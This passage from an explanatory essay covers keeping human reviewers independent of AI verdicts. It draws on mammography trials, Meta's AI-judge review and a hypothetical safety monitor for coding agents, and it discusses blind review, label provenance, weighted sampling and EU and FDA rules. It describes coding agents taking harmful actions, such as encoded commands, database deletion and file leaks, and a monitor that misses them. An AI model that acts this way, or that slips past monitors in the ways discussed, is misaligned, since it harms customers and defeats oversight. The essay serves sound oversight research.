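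Arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI system, some of them for good reason. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and the AI system had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. A pair of arbitrators who checked the marked place and found nothing suspicious could sensibly dismiss the flag. Arbitrators may also have information that the AI system lacks. In another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, readers dismissed more than half of the AI system's extra flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. They recalled 55 of the 1,345 women it flagged, and 11 had cancer.

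Accepting every flag would not be a good solution either. In Warren and colleagues' study, the human reader and the AI system together would have recalled 11.8% of the healthy women before arbitration. Arbitration reduced this to 3.2%. The final results were about as good as with two human readers. The researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and 22% at the second, so the savings depend on having enough people qualified to arbitrate.

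### AI as a sorter and a visible aid

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, also in Sweden, did not keep readers independent of the AI system. The system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Most women therefore had one human reading instead of two. The radiologists also had the system's findings as an aid.

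The results were nevertheless good. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group with ordinary double reading, and that the AI group required 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women.

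| Study | Role of the AI system | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Change in first readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Separate reader, hidden until consensus | 4.7 and 4.5 | 28.0 and 29.3 | 50% fewer |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tags visible at once, alerts after the first judgement | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 | None, since two radiologists read every case |
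| MASAI | Sorter and visible aid | 6.4 and 5.0 | 22 and 20 | 44% fewer |

Readers can't use the table to rank the designs, because the studies used different AI systems and populations. PRAIM's figures also depend on a statistical adjustment for how radiologists chose their cases.

Detection rates can also leave out the errors that matter most here, the cancers that both the reader and the AI system miss. Many of these later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome for the MASAI trial. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. This is strong evidence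 that the AI-supported system was no worse, though the trial did not establish that it was better.

So a reviewer who sees the verdict can still be part of a good system, at least with a strong AI and experienced radiologists. But MASAI compared AI support with no AI, so it doesn't show whether the same radiologists would have caught more cancers if they had read blind first. These studies also don't test retraining. During PRAIM, for example, Vara updated its AI models three times, but never with data from the study.

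### A blind first review for AI judges

Some companies now use parallel review to check AI judges. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for evaluating AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators then audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

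Luo and Gao measure a judge's quality by the share of real problems it catches minus the share of sound cases it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. In the first audit, the AI judge scored −0.022 for detecting failures caused by the agent's own limitations. By then it had been in use for over a year, and the measures of its individual parts had looked acceptable. Its score had risen to 0.55 by the last reported audit.

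The judge and people together also did better than either alone at deciding whether the customer's task was complete. For one agent, the judge was right in 75.6% of conversations, people in 67.9% and the two together in 82.1%. For another, the judge and people were each right in 75.0%, and together in 81.7%. Luo and Gao caution that these are observations from a working system, in which guidelines, training and the judge all changed at once.

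This design still fails to catch mistakes that the judge and the first reviewer share, because those cases never go to the second reviewer. Suppose the coding-agent company adopts it, and the first reviewer, working blind, misses 6 of the 20 harmful actions that the monitor misses each day. Those 6 keep the wrong label, and the other 14 go to the second reviewer. If the second reviewer, who can see the monitor's reasoning, sides with the monitor on half of the 14, then 13 harmful actions get through instead of 6. To find the shared mistakes, the company would have to audit some agreements as well as disagreements.

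Most of the time would go to the blind review, which would take 83 hours for all 10,000 actions. If this reviewer misses 30 harmful actions in total and wrongly suspects 1% of harmless ones, there will be about 234 disagreements a day. Settling them would take about 10 hours, at two and a half minutes each.

Audits can also lose their value over time. After several months of improvement and a plateau, the human labels in Luo and Gao's system came to agree with the auditors' labels on every measure. Luo and Gao take this to mean that human quality could no longer be measured, not that it was perfect. The reviewers may have become very good, but the auditors may also have started to accept the labels they were supposed to check.

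### Arguing against the verdict

A company could instead assign someone to argue that the monitor is wrong. This person has to see the verdict, but has a reason to look for evidence against it. The method could help with flagged actions, more than half of which are false alarms. It would work much less well for unflagged actions, because nearly all of them are harmless and colleagues would soon stop listening to someone who argued that each one was dangerous.

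In the closest evidence, Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, reading arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall, so it must have misled them about some answers that were right. A human critic might do better by finding new evidence, such as by decoding a command. The company could reserve this method for a few high-stakes actions, where an extra hour of investigation is a minor delay compared with the harm of a deleted database. The monitor can still influence the critic if it selects all the cases the critic examines.

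### Rotation, unaided practice and reporting lines

The face experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study suggest that hiding the verdict on one case may not undo the effect of months spent working with the monitor. Rotating reviewers between teams and giving them regular periods without the monitor might help.

The case for rotating reviewers is mostly an inference from these findings. A newcomer has had less time to start judging as the monitor does, but also less time to learn where it fails. If experienced reviewers know to decode commands the monitor hasn't flagged, replacing all of them at once could increase misses. Rotating a few people at a time would preserve some of this knowledge. Rotation also achieves little if the next team uses the same monitor, or one trained on the same labels.

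Reviewers can get unaided practice while doing useful work. Each reviewer could work without the monitor's verdicts one day in ten while the monitor runs in the background, as the AI system did in ScreenTrustCAD. An arbitrator would settle disagreements between reviewer and monitor, so the company would still benefit from the monitor's flags. We don't know whether one day in ten is enough to preserve attention or skill. A trial could randomly assign reviewers different amounts of unaided practice and compare how many of the monitor's misses they catch.

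Separate reporting lines address a different problem, which is that reviewers may have little reason to disagree with the monitor. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager whose duty to find the best candidates can conflict with the duty to correct unfairness in an AI system's rankings. At the coding-agent company, a manager responsible for shipping code quickly should not also set the reviewers' targets, because productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues warn. Rules meant to make reviewers careful can also discourage disagreement. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must write a report when they overrule the monitor, but not when they agree with it, may let a verdict stand even though they know it is wrong.

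Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight, in which some people check individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and others enforce the rules. But when they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, so adding overseers does not always increase oversight. Separate managers also cannot help a reviewer whose judgement the monitor's verdict has already influenced.

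### When the monitor is better than the reviewer

One objection to blind review is that it wastes skilled people's time if the monitor is more accurate than they are. ScreenTrustCAD gives this some support. The AI system alone found 246 cancers, almost as many as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. Adding one radiologist's blind reading of all 55,581 examinations led to 695 more recalls and 15 more detected cancers, or one for every 3,700 readings.

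The benefit can be even smaller on easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations that the AI system tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. Blind review of every such case would be hard to justify if radiologists were scarce and other patients were waiting.

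However, a less accurate reviewer is still useful if they catch errors the monitor misses, and these errors may be unusually serious. The AI system in Lehnen and colleagues' study missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI system found were of a lower-risk type. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly found that two human readers had caught 40 cancers that one reader and the AI system together missed, and 35 of those were high-risk.

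Eisemann and colleagues could also estimate the harm from skipping the tagged examinations only because radiologists had read them. If a programme stopped these readings completely, it would learn that the AI system had got worse only when interval cancers appeared. The coding-agent company might wait even longer, since some harm never comes to light. It could get most of the benefit of blind review with much less work by using it only for actions that could do serious damage, such as changes to a customer database, and for a small random sample of everything else.

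## Keeping the monitor's training data independent of deference

A blind review protects the decision on that case from deference to the monitor, but it protects the next monitor's training data only if the engineers know which labels came from blind reviews.

### Recording how each label was made

The coding-agent company should therefore store each label's *provenance*, meaning how it came about. The record should show whether the reviewer could see the monitor's verdict, what the verdict was, and which version of the monitor gave it. It should also show whether the action reached the reviewer because of a flag or by random selection, and how likely that selection was. Software can easily save this when the reviewer decides, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it a year later.

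Recording each label's provenance reduces the work needed to repair the training data. Suppose the engineers discover that one version of the monitor missed most encoded commands for two months. If it left 500 encoded commands a day unflagged, they can find those 30,000 labels and have someone judge the commands again without seeing the monitor's verdict. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 250 hours, while relabelling all 600,000 actions from those months would take 5,000 hours.

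Guidelines change too, so a label can go out of date even if the reviewer followed the rules at the time. Luo and Gao recommend versioning reference labels and re-auditing them. In Meta's system, reviews of later disagreements changed some labels that experts had already settled.

### Giving blind labels more weight

Training only on blind labels is safest, but a company that does one in 100 of its reviews blind would then discard 99% of its labels. It can instead train on all of them and give errors on blind-labelled actions more weight.

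In the earlier calculation for a new kind of harmful command, the monitor missed 90% of these commands, reviewers who judged for themselves missed 20%, and reviewers deferred to the monitor with probability *d*. Each retraining multiplied the gap between the two miss rates by *d*. If blind labels carry a share *b* of the total weight, each retraining multiplies the gap by (1 − *b*)*d* instead. At *d* = 0.95, three retrainings on assisted labels alone lower the monitor's miss rate only to 80%. If one label in 100 is blind and is counted 100 times, blind labels carry about half the weight, and three retrainings lower the miss rate to about 27%. It can't fall below the reviewers' own 20%.

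Blind reviewers also disagree more, as they did about the video ads, because they have no shared verdict to follow. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers helps if their errors are independent. For example, if each reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions, the majority misses about 10%. But this triples the amount of reading, and it doesn't help if none of the three recognises an encoding. Engineers can also preserve the disagreement in the training data by labelling an action 0.67 instead of 1 when two of three reviewers call it harmful.

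Reviewers sometimes disagree because the question has no settled answer. For example, the company may never have decided whether sending logs to an outside debugging service counts as harmful. In Luo and Gao's system, a disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the AI judge.

Labels from another AI model are a poor substitute for more blind human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues about evaluating a model with many labels from an AI judge and a few correct ones. If the judge is no more capable than the model, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

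### Weighting a random sample

Suppose the company reviews all 179 flagged actions each day and a random 1% of the 9,821 unflagged ones, about 98. The software mixes the two groups and hides the monitor's verdicts, so reviewers label all 277 actions without knowing which ones it flagged. This takes about 2.3 hours a day, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000 actions.

These labels give a distorted picture of the agents' behaviour. About 29% of them are for harmful actions, although only 1% of all actions are harmful. The monitor's misses make up 20% of all harmful actions but only about 0.25% of the harmful ones under review. Engineers can correct both distortions by giving each action a weight of

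1 / chance of review

This is the same principle as the urn correction for patrols. An unflagged action has a 1 in 100 chance of review, so each one that is reviewed counts 100 times in the training data.

| Group | Actions a day | Reviewed | Harmful actions reviewed, on average | Weight | Harmful actions after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 179 | 179 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 9,821 | 98 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

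The weighted total is right on average, but any one sample can be far off because harmful actions are so rare. On about four days in five, the sample contains none of the monitor's 20 misses, and the estimate is zero. On the other days it is at least 100. Over a 30-day month the monitor misses 600 harmful actions, and the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(600 × 0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 244

The month's sample will usually contain between 2 and 11 misses, so the estimate will be somewhere between 200 and 1,100.

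Training on such a sample is even less reliable than using it for counting. Suppose one kind of harmful action gets past the monitor once a day. A month's sample has a 74% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the next monitor learns nothing about it. If the sample contains one example, that example is weighted as 100 actions when there were only 30, and the monitor may learn an accidental detail, such as the name of the file involved. Engineers can limit the largest weights to make training steadier, but the monitor's misses will then count for too little again.

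Sampling suspicious actions more often is better, as long as every action has some chance of review. Suppose the 500 unflagged encoded commands include 16 of the day's 20 misses. The company could review one in 10 of these commands and one in 200 of the other unflagged actions, with almost the same amount of reading. The expected number of misses in a month's sample would rise from 6 to 49, giving the next monitor far more to learn from. The standard deviation of the estimated total would fall only from 244 to 168, because each missed plain command in the sample would count as 200 misses.

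Weights also magnify the reviewers' false alarms. Luo and Gao give the general relationship:

share labelled harmful = false positive rate + (detection rate − false positive rate) × true share

If blind reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and mislabel 1% of harmless ones, they will label 1.16% of the unflagged actions harmful. The weighted estimate is then 114 misses a day instead of 20, and the next monitor will train on false alarms that each count 100 times. An expert should therefore check every unflagged action that a blind reviewer calls harmful, which is only about one a day.

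### Labels from later outcomes

Sometimes the company learns later that an action was harmful, such as when a customer restores a deleted database from a backup or a security team finds private files on a public website. These discoveries don't depend on whether the reviewer deferred, so engineers can trace the action in the log and correct its label. Like complaints, they will mostly concern visible harm, which blocked actions don't cause.

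Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Suppose 40% of harmful uploads are discovered within a month and 80% within six months. Engineers who label all the remaining uploads "harmless" after a month will mislabel 60% of the harmful ones. Waiting six months reduces this to 20%, but by then the company may be using different agents. The engineers should therefore use a discovered harm to correct a label, but not treat the absence of a complaint as proof that an action was harmless.

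Despite the delay, outcomes can expose errors that several AI systems share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. Checking one model's forecasts against another's would have missed much of this error.

### Keeping another monitor for comparison

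The company can keep an old monitor running in the background after replacing it. The earlier monitor trained on a security firm's records caught 12 of 20 encoded commands, while its successor caught none. The old monitor would still flag those 12, so comparing the two would show that the new one misses them. People need to read only the actions on which the two disagree. The old monitor will gradually become out of date, and it can't reveal the eight commands that both miss.

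A second monitor trained on the same assisted labels adds much less. If reviewers have approved the encoded commands, both monitors learn that such commands are harmless. A second monitor with a different design may correct some of the first one's random errors, but the better each monitor fits the labels, the more of their mistakes it reproduces.

Even models trained separately may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

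Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent monitors that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases will agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers models choose and how confident they are.

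Goel and colleagues also asked AI judges to mark written answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's larger Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. In another experiment, larger models trained on smaller models' labels improved more when the two had started with different mistakes. A comparison monitor may therefore be most useful as a source of labels when its errors differ from the main monitor's. These results are correlations from tests with clear answers, and the models are now old, so they don't show how similar today's monitors of coding agents are.

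Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable differences in interpretation. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

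On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models was right, so some model gave the right answer on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong. It may therefore be more useful to have people examine the actions that monitors disagree on than to decide the answer by vote. People would still have to read many disagreements, and errors that every model shared would stay hidden.

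Choosing a monitor from another developer doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested overseers that read models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The company should choose a comparison monitor by counting how many of the main monitor's misses each candidate catches on blind-labelled actions.

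The same paper offers a check that needs no labels. Each model judges a statement and its opposite separately, and if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A company could ask two monitors whether an action is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. But monitors that consistently call a harmful action harmless would pass this test.

### When freezing the monitor is worse than updating it

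Collecting 100 blind-labelled misses before retraining would take about 17 months with the one-in-100 sample and about two months with the targeted sample. Freezing the monitor until then prevents it from learning new errors but also delays corrections.

Freezing the monitor is better only if it is already more accurate than the labels it would learn from. If it misses 90% of the new kind of harmful command, even labels from reviewers who defer 95% of the time will slowly improve it, so freezing is worse. If it misses only 10%, retraining on the same reviewers' labels will push its miss rate up towards 20%, so freezing is better.

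Updates can also add errors. In the earlier example, where the threshold rose with every update, the miss rate settled at 28% with moderate deference and 61% with heavy deference. A frozen monitor that misses 35% would eventually be worse than the updated one under moderate deference and much better under heavy deference.

The company can still make some changes while it waits. When a new attack appears, engineers can write a rule against it or train the monitor on examples they made themselves, whose answers they know. Before releasing any update, they can compare it with the frozen version using recent blind labels that experts have checked.

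### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act addresses both deference and feedback in high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in some regulated products. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

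*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take "appropriate mitigation measures" against any such feedback loops. Label feedback fits this description well. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it monthly and it stays fixed in between.

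Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their designs later change significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A provider that retrains an older system every month will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

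Article 15 sets a goal but doesn't prescribe a method. Blind labels, weighted random review, outcome labels and comparison monitors could all help a provider meet it. The Act's rules on data governance and record-keeping would be a natural place to require label provenance. However, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Act gives providers little practical guidance on how to comply.

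Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent review in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Both start from a match the system proposed, so they may be independent of each other but not of the system.

Technical standards could be more specific, and the law presumes that systems conforming to them meet the matching requirements. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the standards should refer to current research on automation bias. They also criticise Article 14 for making providers responsible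 for awareness of the bias when its causes lie partly with the organisations that use the systems.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a legal case, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Blind labels with good provenance would provide some of the missing evidence, since they show how an organisation's reviewers decide without seeing the monitor's verdict. Such measures would probably be voluntary for the coding-agent company, because the Act does not list checking coding agents as a high-risk use.

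The most relevant American rules apply to medical software. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. For AI devices, the FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate the result. A manufacturer could use the plan to commit to blind labels or a comparison model, but the law doesn't require either.

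The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images, such as the breast-screening systems, don't qualify. The review condition doesn't require doctors to reach their own judgement before seeing a recommendation, so a doctor who checks the reasons afterwards still produces an assisted label.
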